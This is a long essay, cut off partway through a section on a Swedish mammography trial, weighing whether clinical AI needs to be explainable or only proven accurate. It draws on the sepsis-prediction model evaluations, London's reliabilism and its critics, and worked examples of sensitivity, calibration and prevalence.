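# Does Clinical AI Need to Be Explainable, or Only Proven Accurate?

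## What is the argument about?

Clinical AI is software that uses a patient's records, images or test results to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a disease. Hospitals use it to read scans, screen emergency calls and warn staff about patients who may be getting worse. In many of these systems, nobody can follow how the inputs lead to the output. Doctors, philosophers, computer scientists and regulators disagree about whether that matters once tests have shown the output is usually right.

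In 2026 Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* described an elderly woman who arrived at an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment is critical. Protocol then required staff to check her vital signs immediately and give her intravenous fluids. Her nurse, Adam Hart, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and fluid they could not clear might build up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted on the fluids because of the alert, but Hart refused to give them. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without the extra fluid.

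The article leaves out what the screen displayed besides the flag. If it displayed nothing else, the physician had to weigh the warning without knowing whether it came from a laboratory result nobody had looked at yet or from the low blood pressure everybody in the room could see. A reason on the screen might have made the source clear, but the physician would still have had to decide whether to give fluids, and that depended more on the woman's kidneys than on her odds of sepsis.

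### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations after the fact

A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separated two causes: the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. The sepsis model of Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, illustrates both. Version 1, released in 2018, was a proprietary logistic regression, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A logistic regression multiplies each input *x* (heart rate, say) by a fixed weight *b*, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

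risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Anyone who has the weights can redo the sum for a given patient, but the model is a black box to everyone else. Version 2, from 2022, uses 66 inputs and adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Publishing every tree would not help a nurse follow the model.

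An interpretable model is simple enough that people can follow how it calculates each output. A short scoring rule or a decision tree with a few branches usually qualifies. Rudin describes a spectrum of interpretability rather than giving an all-purpose definition, because what people can follow varies by field. The spectrum runs from models in which a reader can see how all the variables act together to models that only satisfy some constraint, such as that the predicted risk must never fall as a certain measurement rises.

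A post hoc explanation leaves the black box in place and uses a separate method to explain its output afterward. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. Developers fit a second, simpler model to the black box's predictions rather than to the patients' actual outcomes. The simpler model serves as the explanation, while the black box still makes the predictions. Other methods examine the black box directly. The result is often a feature attribution, which assigns each input, such as a lab value, a share of the output. For images, it is often a saliency map, a heat map marking the parts of the picture that most influenced the output.

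People confuse interpretable models with post hoc explanations partly because the two can look the same on a screen. A logistic regression and a feature attribution for a neural network can both list age, blood pressure and creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) with a number beside each. The regression's numbers are the terms of the sum that produced the risk, while the attribution's numbers are estimates of what a different and much larger calculation did. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so it is completely faithful. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be, because one that matched the black box everywhere would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box.

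Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Babic and colleagues call only the first kind "interpretable" and only the second "explainable", while Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, uses "explainable AI" for both. A demand for "explainable" medical AI can therefore mean replacing the model or just adding a display to it.

### Explaining an output and justifying it

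A local explanation describes how a model reached its output for one patient. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, gives a hypothetical example in which a model predicts kidney failure in an intensive care patient, and the explanation attributes 25% of the prediction to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to high creatinine. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all patients, for example with a curve of the average predicted risk as creatinine rises. The curve may look medically sensible even when the model is wrong about an unusual patient, and a sensible explanation for one patient gives an auditor little evidence of how the model behaves on others.

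Neither kind shows that the output is right. The computer scientist William Swartout made this distinction in *XPLAIN* (1983), long before deep learning. He worked on an existing expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, which advised physicians on doses of digitalis. Digitalis strengthens the heartbeat, but the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one. The program could describe its own steps. For example, when a patient's blood calcium was above 10, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. It could not give the medical reason for that step. High calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which raises the danger of a lethal rhythm. The program could run well without that knowledge, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

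Swartout thought most physicians would reject such an adviser. Physicians question a human consultant and expect an answer grounded in sound medical principles. When medical students and fellows tried the digitalis program in 1979, they asked how it had calculated a figure and also why anyone would want to reduce the dose. Swartout's remedy was a second program that wrote the adviser from stated medical facts and principles and recorded every step. The adviser could then use that record to justify its advice.

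That remedy is not available for deep learning. A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units, and a training procedure adjusts the weights between them, often millions, until the outputs match labelled examples. Nobody writes the network's rules, so there is no designer's reasoning to record. Researchers instead began probing finished models from outside, and two attribution methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), became the common tools. Both address how an output arose, which is the part of Swartout's demand that the old digitalis program could already meet. By 2021 criticism had reached leading journals. Babic and colleagues warned in *Science* against requiring such explanations, and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) published *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*.

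Users may also mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the disease. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated a population in which they set the causes of kidney disease. Diabetes caused both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, and insulin had no effect on the kidneys. They trained a model on data that left out diabetes. It predicted well, and SHAP ranked insulin as the most important input. The ranking described the model accurately, but a patient who read it as advice and stopped taking insulin would come to harm. Readers of a fully interpretable model can make the same mistake, because it too learns associations.

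### What it means to show that a model works

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites an outside evaluation of the first Epic model on 38,455 hospitalisations, which found a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Only 12% of alerts were correct, a share called the positive predictive value. Suppose that 65 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model flags about 21 of them and misses 44. It also flags 17% of the other 935, about 159 people, so only 21 of its 180 alerts are correct.

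These figures depend on the score threshold that triggers an alert. Lowering it catches more patients who have the disease but also causes more false alarms. To compare models across all thresholds, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The first Epic model had an AUROC of 0.63 in that evaluation.

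Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match actual outcomes. If the predicted risk is 20% for each of a hundred patients, about twenty of them should turn out to have the disease. Halving every predicted risk would not change the ranking of patients or the AUROC, but it would mislead any doctor who read the numbers as probabilities. Clinicians cannot catch this error at the bedside because they see one alert at a time.

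Internal validation tests a model on the data used to build it, or on other data from the same source, for example by repeatedly building the model without a portion of the data and testing it on that portion. External validation then tests the finished model on patients from other places or periods. Performance often drops here. One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the patients or equipment in the data used to build the model and those where it is later used. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of 45 studies of models that predict sepsis after surgery, describes one model whose AUROC fell from 0.78 in internal validation to 0.60 in external validation. Only 15 of the 45 studies included an independent evaluation, and only 9 explicitly analyzed calibration.

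Passing one test doesn't prove that a model will be accurate everywhere, either. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Such variation is normal. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that nobody can prove a model valid for all times and places.

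An impact study, ideally a randomised trial, measures how using a model affects decisions and patients. Hildt describes a trial in Copenhagen of a neural network that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests, without giving reasons. On recorded calls, it had recognised more arrests than the dispatchers had, and sooner. In the randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers who worked without them. Hildt suspects that the missing explanations contributed, along with poor training and frequent false alarms, but nobody has studied the dispatchers' reasons. Both sides of the argument can cite this trial, because testing exposed the failure and explanations might have prevented it.

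### The positions

One camp holds that a black box is acceptable once rigorous testing has shown that it works. This position applies reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not anyone can explain that process. Its best-known advocate in medicine is the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy above explanation. Defenders argue that medicine already relies on drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, on the strength of trials, and that to be consistent it should judge software by the same kind of evidence. They add that patients are harmed if a hospital rejects the more accurate model because nobody can explain its outputs. To guard against error, they propose more and better testing in the setting where the model will be used.

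The other camp holds that safety, accountability and the patient's rights require explanations. The philosopher Luciano Floridi would add explicability to the four classic principles of medical ethics (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice). Trial results come from the trial's participants, but the clinician is treating a patient who was not in it. Without reasons for the output, the clinician has no rational way to resolve a disagreement with the machine and cannot tell whether the output comes from signs of disease or from a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease. The clinician is still accountable for the decision, and the patient has to consent to it.

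Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend over six years. They also found that many arguments for explanations treat a black box that advises a clinician as if it made the decision alone. They reject black boxes that act autonomously, but see no comparable case against those a clinician can overrule.

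Several authors fit neither camp. Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rest on models people can understand, so she rejects post hoc explanations and argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start. Grote is less strict and favours combining deep learning with interpretable components. For diagnosis and treatment, Babic and colleagues prefer clinical trials to explanations, but they make an exception for rationing. If a model decides who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would accept some loss of accuracy for rules everyone can inspect beforehand. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, concede that post hoc explanations only approximate the model but defend them as one useful aid among several. Hildt would decide separately for each tool whether it needs to be explainable.

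### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Much of the disagreement comes from speaking of "explanation" without naming the person who is to receive it.

| Who | What they need to find out | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why the model fails, and whether it has learned a shortcut | Global explanations, plus local ones for the cases it got wrong |
| Regulator | Whether the product is safe and effective for its stated use, and who answers for it | Test results, records of the data and design, sometimes the model itself |
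| Clinician | Whether to follow this output for this patient | A local explanation, the uncertainty, error rates in similar patients |
| Patient | What the result means and what the options are | A plain account of the result, how certain it is, and the clinician's own recommendation |

Needs differ even within a single row. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) points out that an endoscopist may need to see where a lesion lies, while a pathologist may need evidence traceable to the tissue. Many current explanation methods suit developers who want to improve their systems better than they suit clinicians, according to *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (2026), a review of AI in devices that interact with the nervous system. For example, an engineer with time to study a thousand scans can use heat maps to find that a model relies on a shortcut, but a heat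 map may be of no use to a radiologist who has two minutes to read one scan.

The aim for clinicians is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The Copenhagen dispatchers seemed indifferent to their AI. The opposite danger is automation bias, accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Babic and colleagues and Hatherley and colleagues disagree about whether post hoc explanations help doctors rely on AI appropriately. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use such explanations to generate hypotheses, but expect them to give doctors a false sense of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues expect them, under the right conditions, to help doctors tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Experiments with clinicians, unlike philosophical argument, can decide between these predictions.

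## Why do some hold that validated accuracy is enough?

In 2019, Alex John London argued that medical AI should be judged by its test results. He began with an expectation, dating back to the ancient Greeks, that an expert should be able to say why a recommendation is right. Structural engineers can do this. They know which features of a site and its materials affect a bridge, can calculate how a design will behave under load, and can tell a town council which parts of the plan it could change to save money. Swartout expected much the same of a program that advised on digitalis. London answered that engineers can explain their decisions because they know nearly all the causes that act on a bridge, while doctors know only some of the causes that act on a patient.

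### Treatments that worked and theories that failed

London's first premise is that medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. When London wrote, they had prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody was sure why it helped. Even when researchers have a theory of how a drug should work, the drug often fails. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never get approval for any use, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials before approval, fail there.

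His next premise is that tested results are often sounder than the theories people offer to explain them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed they were wrong. Oncologists also relied on a false theory when they gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. In both cases, patients went through harsher treatment because the reasoning sounded right. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. Researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely to develop cancer and to die than those who took neither.

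London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, showing that something works matters more than explaining how it works. He cites Aristotle's example that someone who knows only that chicken is healthy can feed a patient well, while someone who knows only that lean meat is healthy may not know which meats are lean.

The medical history is good evidence that a persuasive theory cannot replace a trial. It is weaker evidence against the position of most critics of black boxes, who want an explanation as well as a trial. The surgeons' theory was also about why tumours return, whereas an explanation of a model describes a calculation. The failure of radical mastectomy is therefore not direct evidence against a scoring rule that a doctor can read.

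London has a separate argument against such rules. He cites a model that linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital. A doctor who can see that link learns nothing about how to keep the patient out of hospital, and may be tempted to use the model for a purpose nobody has tested. The simulated insulin example showed that this danger is real, but it is a reason to tell doctors what the model cannot be used for, which is possible whether or not they can read the model.

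### The "lethal prejudice"

Suppose two models read the same scans and raise the same number of false alarms. One finds 85% of cancers by reasoning that doctors can follow, while the other finds 90% by a process they can't. Among 1,000 people with cancer, a hospital that chooses the first model will miss 50 more cases than if it had chosen the second. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because choosing a less accurate model puts patients' health at risk.

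London opposes only a blanket requirement for interpretability. He would accept the less accurate model given concrete assurance of a benefit to patients that made up for the lost accuracy. In the example, doctors who could follow that model might catch enough of its mistakes to close the gap. He puts the burden of proof on whoever prefers the simpler model, which seems fair whenever the difference in accuracy is real, though Rudin disputes that there usually is a difference.

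The charge also holds only if more accurate outputs lead to better care. Blackman and Veerapen record the objection that this may not happen, because people respond differently to a machine's output than to their own judgment or a colleague's advice. The Copenhagen dispatchers, for example, gained no significant benefit from their software's alerts.

London's own conditions go a long way towards meeting this objection:

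- Regulators should restrict each system to the specific tasks for which testing has shown it to be accurate, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats, and should discourage other likely uses.
- Developers should test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for the limits beyond which it stops being reliable.
- Before hospitals adopt it, a prospective trial should compare it with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. If it does the same job as clinicians, researchers should compare the two directly.
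- Hospitals should keep auditing it as clinical conditions change.

A model that is merely accurate on old records fails the third condition. Some model builders accept a similar standard. The 2021 paper *OASIS +*, which describes a model that predicts deaths in hospital, argues that predictive models should meet the same standard as medications, and that hospitals should adopt a model if patients do better when their doctors are randomly assigned to see its results.

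Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, replied to London that a good test score can hide bad reasoning. They also argue that developers who can look inside a model can find and fix faults on a computer, long before a trial, at far less cost than a drug company faces when a compound fails. London could accept the second point and keep his conclusion, because it gives developers a reason to use explanations but does not settle whether a doctor needs one at the bedside.

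### Evidence-based medicine

McCoy and colleagues (2022) connected the accuracy view to evidence-based medicine, which bases care on the best available research and ranks statistical results above reasoning from mechanisms. In passages that Blackman and Veerapen quote, McCoy's team add acetaminophen (paracetamol), metformin for diabetes, many antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery to the list of treatments that doctors use without fully understanding them. They also give an example of reasoning from a mechanism that misled doctors. Drugs that suppress abnormal heart rhythms were expected to protect people who had had heart attacks, but when doctors gave them as a preventive, more patients died of abnormal rhythms. McCoy and colleagues conclude that explainability is valuable only to the extent that it improves performance or trust.

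Critics of this view also appeal to evidence-based medicine, which asks clinicians to judge whether the evidence applies to the patient in front of them. They say that nobody can do that with an unexplained output. Blackman and Veerapen think a doctor can, by examining how developers built and tested the model, as with a drug trial, and checking whether the training data included patients of similar age or ethnicity. This check works only for characteristics that the developers recorded and published, so it does not help when a patient is unusual in a way that nobody thought to record.

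The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, however, hold that a causal claim needs both statistical evidence and a plausible mechanism, according to Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*. Their rule does not apply to a model that estimates the chance that a scan shows cancer, because the estimate is not a causal claim. But a recommendation for chemotherapy implies that the treatment will help the patient, which is a causal claim. Accuracy on past records cannot establish that claim, because the records do not show what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment. The case for accuracy alone is therefore stronger for diagnosis and prognosis than for treatment advice.

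### Reliability as a reason to believe

London says little about why a good test record should justify belief in the next output. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had worked on that question for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They illustrate their answer, computational reliabilism, with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good coffee, tomorrow's will probably be good as well. If an unreliable machine made it by luck, today's cup is a much poorer guide. In symbols:

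P(next result is right | a reliable process produced the earlier ones) > P(next result is right | an unreliable process got the earlier ones right by luck)

The inequality is hard to dispute, and it says nothing about how the machine works. The difficulty lies in telling which kind of machine one has. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, brought the idea into medicine with an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They take over four signs of reliability from the earlier work:

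- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares the system's answers with solutions that people already know to be correct, and validation compares them with data from experiments.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is only a by-product of some simplification in it.
- **A history of successes and failures.** This covers how earlier systems and methods of the same kind have performed in use.
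- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge and approve the system and what it produces.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that opening the black box would not settle whether to trust it. If a second program explains dose-AI by listing the factors behind each dose, the doctor has to trust that program, which may have left out an important variable. A third program could check the second, but the doctor would have to trust that one too. This regress is a good argument against explanations from a separate program, but it doesn't apply to a scoring rule that doctors can read without one.

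*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. They say that reliability without transparency is enough to justify belief, but elsewhere in the same article they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma repeat that their approach is an alternative to transparency and does not require anyone to look inside the algorithm, but they do not explain why they had called transparency necessary.

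A more serious criticism is that an algorithm can stop being reliable without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how dangerous a tumour is. A toxic factory has raised the risk of severe cancer in one postal district, so when a scan is unclear the algorithm rightly favours the more serious diagnosis for people who live there. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still makes the same adjustment, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Once a tumour is out, nobody can tell that it was harmless, so the algorithm's record looks as good as ever. Véliz and colleagues say that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment, and that the four signs of reliability would not. A trial from before the factory closed would not reveal it either, so the example is also a problem for London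 unless his audits include new comparisons of treated and untreated patients.

Durán and Jongsma replied that their list was never meant to be complete. For example, they would accept a measure of the model's uncertainty as a further sign of reliability. Later work has expanded the list. Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and counts an algorithm as reliable only if people apply such checks when they specify, code, use and maintain it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes three groups of checks in the newer version of his theory: technical robustness, sound scientific practice, and acceptance by the communities that use the results. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds evidence that people and AI do better together than apart. It also describes reliability as a defeasible reason, one that later evidence can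 overturn. These additions make the theory more plausible but harder to apply, since a hospital must now weigh many kinds of evidence without a formula for combining them.

Durán and Jongsma insist that a doctor who is right to believe an algorithm's output may still not be right to act on it, so they would not let an accurate system decide alone. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups put safety first, and both can accept the same prediction. Véliz and colleagues object that facts and values cannot always be separated so neatly. If a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, the recommendation may already contain a judgment about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither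 doctor nor patient can see that judgment. This objection is strong against systems that recommend treatments but weaker against those that only estimate a risk, although, as Véliz and colleagues point out, even a diagnosis can contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy body.

Mattioli and Pelillo side with critics of reliabilism who say that trust needs justification as well as accuracy. They distinguish trust from mere reliance, which rests on past performance. A reliabilist would answer that a long and well-tested record is a justification. If a doctor's decision is questioned, the reliabilist would accept evidence that the system is usually right, while the critics want a reason that applies to the particular patient.

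### Trusting what others have checked

Doctors rarely examine a test record themselves, and many know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe. They know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts have studied and used it. Babic and colleagues think this is reason enough to trust the drug, and that doctors need no more than this to trust an AI system. They compare medical AI to a credence good, something people use because they trust someone else's assessment of it.

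This describes doctors' work well, since no physician could check the evidence for every drug, test and scanner in a hospital. But the trust is justified only if someone else has checked that evidence properly, and in 2021 Babic and colleagues themselves reported that the checking of AI devices was limited. Most had reached the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues therefore called for more trials, at least for riskier devices. Until someone runs them, a doctor who trusts an AI system because the FDA cleared it may be wrongly assuming that it passed a clinical trial.

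### Are doctors any easier to understand?

London finally compares clinical AI with doctors. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in trials, so a doctor adjusts for age, other illnesses and much else, and often cannot say exactly how. Another doctor with the same training might reach a different conclusion from the same facts. London describes this judgment as the work of a neural network in the clinician's head, which nobody else can inspect. He argues that if medicine accepts judgment it cannot inspect from doctors, it cannot reject software for being opaque.

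*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) developed the point into a general charge of double standards. People easily give reasons for their decisions, but these are often after-the-fact rationalisations. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had turned down and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

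Such experiments show that people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons, but not how often doctors are wrong about theirs. A doctor who orders a scan usually has notes, test results and a guideline to point to, while the participants had only a feeling about a face.

Zerilli and colleagues also want more explanation than some who cite them do. They support a right to an explanation but oppose demands to see a machine's inner workings, because nobody asks a judge or a doctor for a map of their brain. They argue that a few sentences naming the deciding factor are enough from a person and should be enough from a machine. Their argument therefore doesn't support the view that test results are enough without any explanation.

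Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and that if so, nobody should demand more transparency from it. He disputes the second because human minds are all opaque in much the same way, and long experience has taught people what to expect from them, while AI systems differ from one another, change quickly, and may go wrong in new ways. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. Hill's objection is convincing for a new system, but it becomes weaker as evidence about a particular system accumulates, and London points out that software's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than a clinician's. A hospital that has audited one unchanging model for years may know more about that model's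 mistakes than about those of a doctor it hired last month.

Another reply is that a person can be questioned. *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a British paper from 2020, accepts that the brain is a black box but notes that a patient can talk with a doctor and probe the parts of a decision that matter to them. Chatbots can now hold conversations too, so the reply has to rest on what a person's answer leads to. Peters says that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. A doctor who tells a colleague that she is withholding fluids because the patient's kidneys are failing has in effect committed herself to reconsidering if the kidneys turn out to be healthy, and to treating the next such patient the same way. Colleagues can hold her to that. A program that generates explanations for a black box does not constrain what the black box does next. Peters claims only that this sometimes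 makes people more transparent than machines, and his point holds even if the doctor's first account of her reasons was partly a rationalisation.

Durán and Jongsma argue that people can also be held responsible for decisions made with a black box. Doctors already answer for decisions based on MRI scans, they note, although few could explain how the scanner works. Blackman and Veerapen reject the comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They instead compare black boxes with clinical guidelines, in which about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors follow guidelines, depart from them when a patient's case calls for it, and answer for the choice either way.

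A doctor can treat a black box in the same way, and defend relying on it by pointing to its test results. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma also ask that doctors understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. These requirements apply to the doctor rather than the software, but they still go beyond accuracy. A doctor who meets them can notice a mislabelled blood sample or an absurd dose. If the inputs are sound and the output is plausible but wrong, she has only the test results to go on, and she can rely on them for her patient only if the tests included enough patients like him.

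## Is an unexplained model like a drug of unknown mechanism?

A doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it, even though nobody is sure how it works. She has made a diagnosis, checked the patient's kidneys and weighed the alternatives. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote considers lithium a poor comparison because the doctor knows what went into her decision to prescribe, but not what went into a model's output. She doesn't know how lithium will act on the patient's brain once she has prescribed it, but with a model she doesn't know the reasoning that leads to the decision.

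London's argument can still hold despite this difference. It requires only that a trial support a model as well as it supports a drug, so that good results in the patients tested are a reason to expect good results in the next patient. This depends on where the hospital is, which version of the software it runs, who reads the output, and whether anyone has run a trial.

### From one hospital to the next

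Grote argues that trial results carry over to ordinary practice better for drugs than for models. If a drug trial included people from all the relevant groups, doctors often assume the drug will have about the same effect in ordinary practice. A model, however, can lose accuracy at another hospital in the same city, because that hospital may treat different patients, label its data differently or use different cameras. Deep learning is especially vulnerable to such distribution shifts because it uses so many inputs. Grote gives the example of software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The software outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but it could not grade many photographs taken in poor lighting at a Thai hospital.

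Grote acknowledges that philosophers also dispute how far drug results carry over to new settings. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that drug trials often enrol unrepresentative patients, differ from everyday practice and go out of date. Drugs and AI models therefore differ in how well their results carry over only by degree, but there is good reason for the difference. Kidneys clear lithium in much the same way across a city, whereas the lighting, cameras and record-keeping that can affect a model vary from one building to the next.

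Blackman and Veerapen reply that a model performs poorly in a new place because of its algorithm and training data. They argue that doctors can detect this risk if developers are open about how they built the model, and that explaining each output would not remove it, since a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. They are right about explanations. A heat map, for example, does not correct a badly lit photograph. But their alternative depends on information that developers seldom publish. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public records of 691 devices and found demographic details for only 31.

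Even a model that stays equally good at telling the sick from the healthy can become less useful when it moves. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The chance that a positive result is right also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

chance that a positive is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

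In a ward where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the model flags 180 of them and 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so 180 of its 260 positives, or 69%, are correct. In a clinic where 20 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 18 of them and 98 of the 980 healthy patients, so 18 of its 116 positives, or about 16%, are correct. A doctor who learned to trust the model on the ward and kept believing its positives in the clinic would be wrong on roughly five of every six.

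A drug's benefit also depends on the patients who receive it. A drug that halves the risk of death saves 100 lives per 1,000 patients where 20% would otherwise die, but 10 where 2% would. Doctors already allow for this when they decide whom to treat, and a hospital that knows its own prevalence can do the same for a model. Prevalence alone is therefore a poor reason to reject the comparison between models and drugs.

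Sensitivity and specificity can also change, which is a more serious problem. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, they set the alert threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases. Specificity was 83% at the University of Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, so applying Michigan's specificity there would have led to an estimate that about 6% of alerts were correct. In fact 20% were, compared with 13% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan's cases were harder because sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is more difficult to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. MetroHealth could not have worked out the model's accuracy there from Michigan's results and had to measure it on its own patients.

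### The first Epic model

Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients. Hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model when Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). In that test the model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model caught 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. The alert added little to the care of the other 660.

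In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to Epic having measured the wrong thing. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and do not reliably show who had the disease. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

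Drug trials can go wrong in the same way. The drugs that suppressed abnormal heart rhythms had the effect their makers measured, but more patients died. But regulators ask for large trials before a drug goes on sale, whereas this test appeared three years after the model's release.

The case is weaker evidence for explanations than it may seem. The first version was a logistic regression, so its failure had nothing to do with the complexity of deep learning. It was opaque to hospitals only because Epic kept the formula secret. Publishing the formula might have helped. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely causes of the model's poor performance, and an outsider who saw antibiotics in the formula could have asked whether the model was merely detecting that treatment had begun. But the formula would not have shown that the labels were faulty. To find that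 out, somebody had to compare the predictions with a better record of who had sepsis.

Other hospitals then tested the first version with very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's second version beat the first in all four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, but between 74% and 87% of its alerts were still false. They did not measure whether it saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

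### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers in southwest Sweden tested an unexplained model in the way London recommends. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women who came for breast screening to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, Transpara, a commercial deep learning system, first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total.

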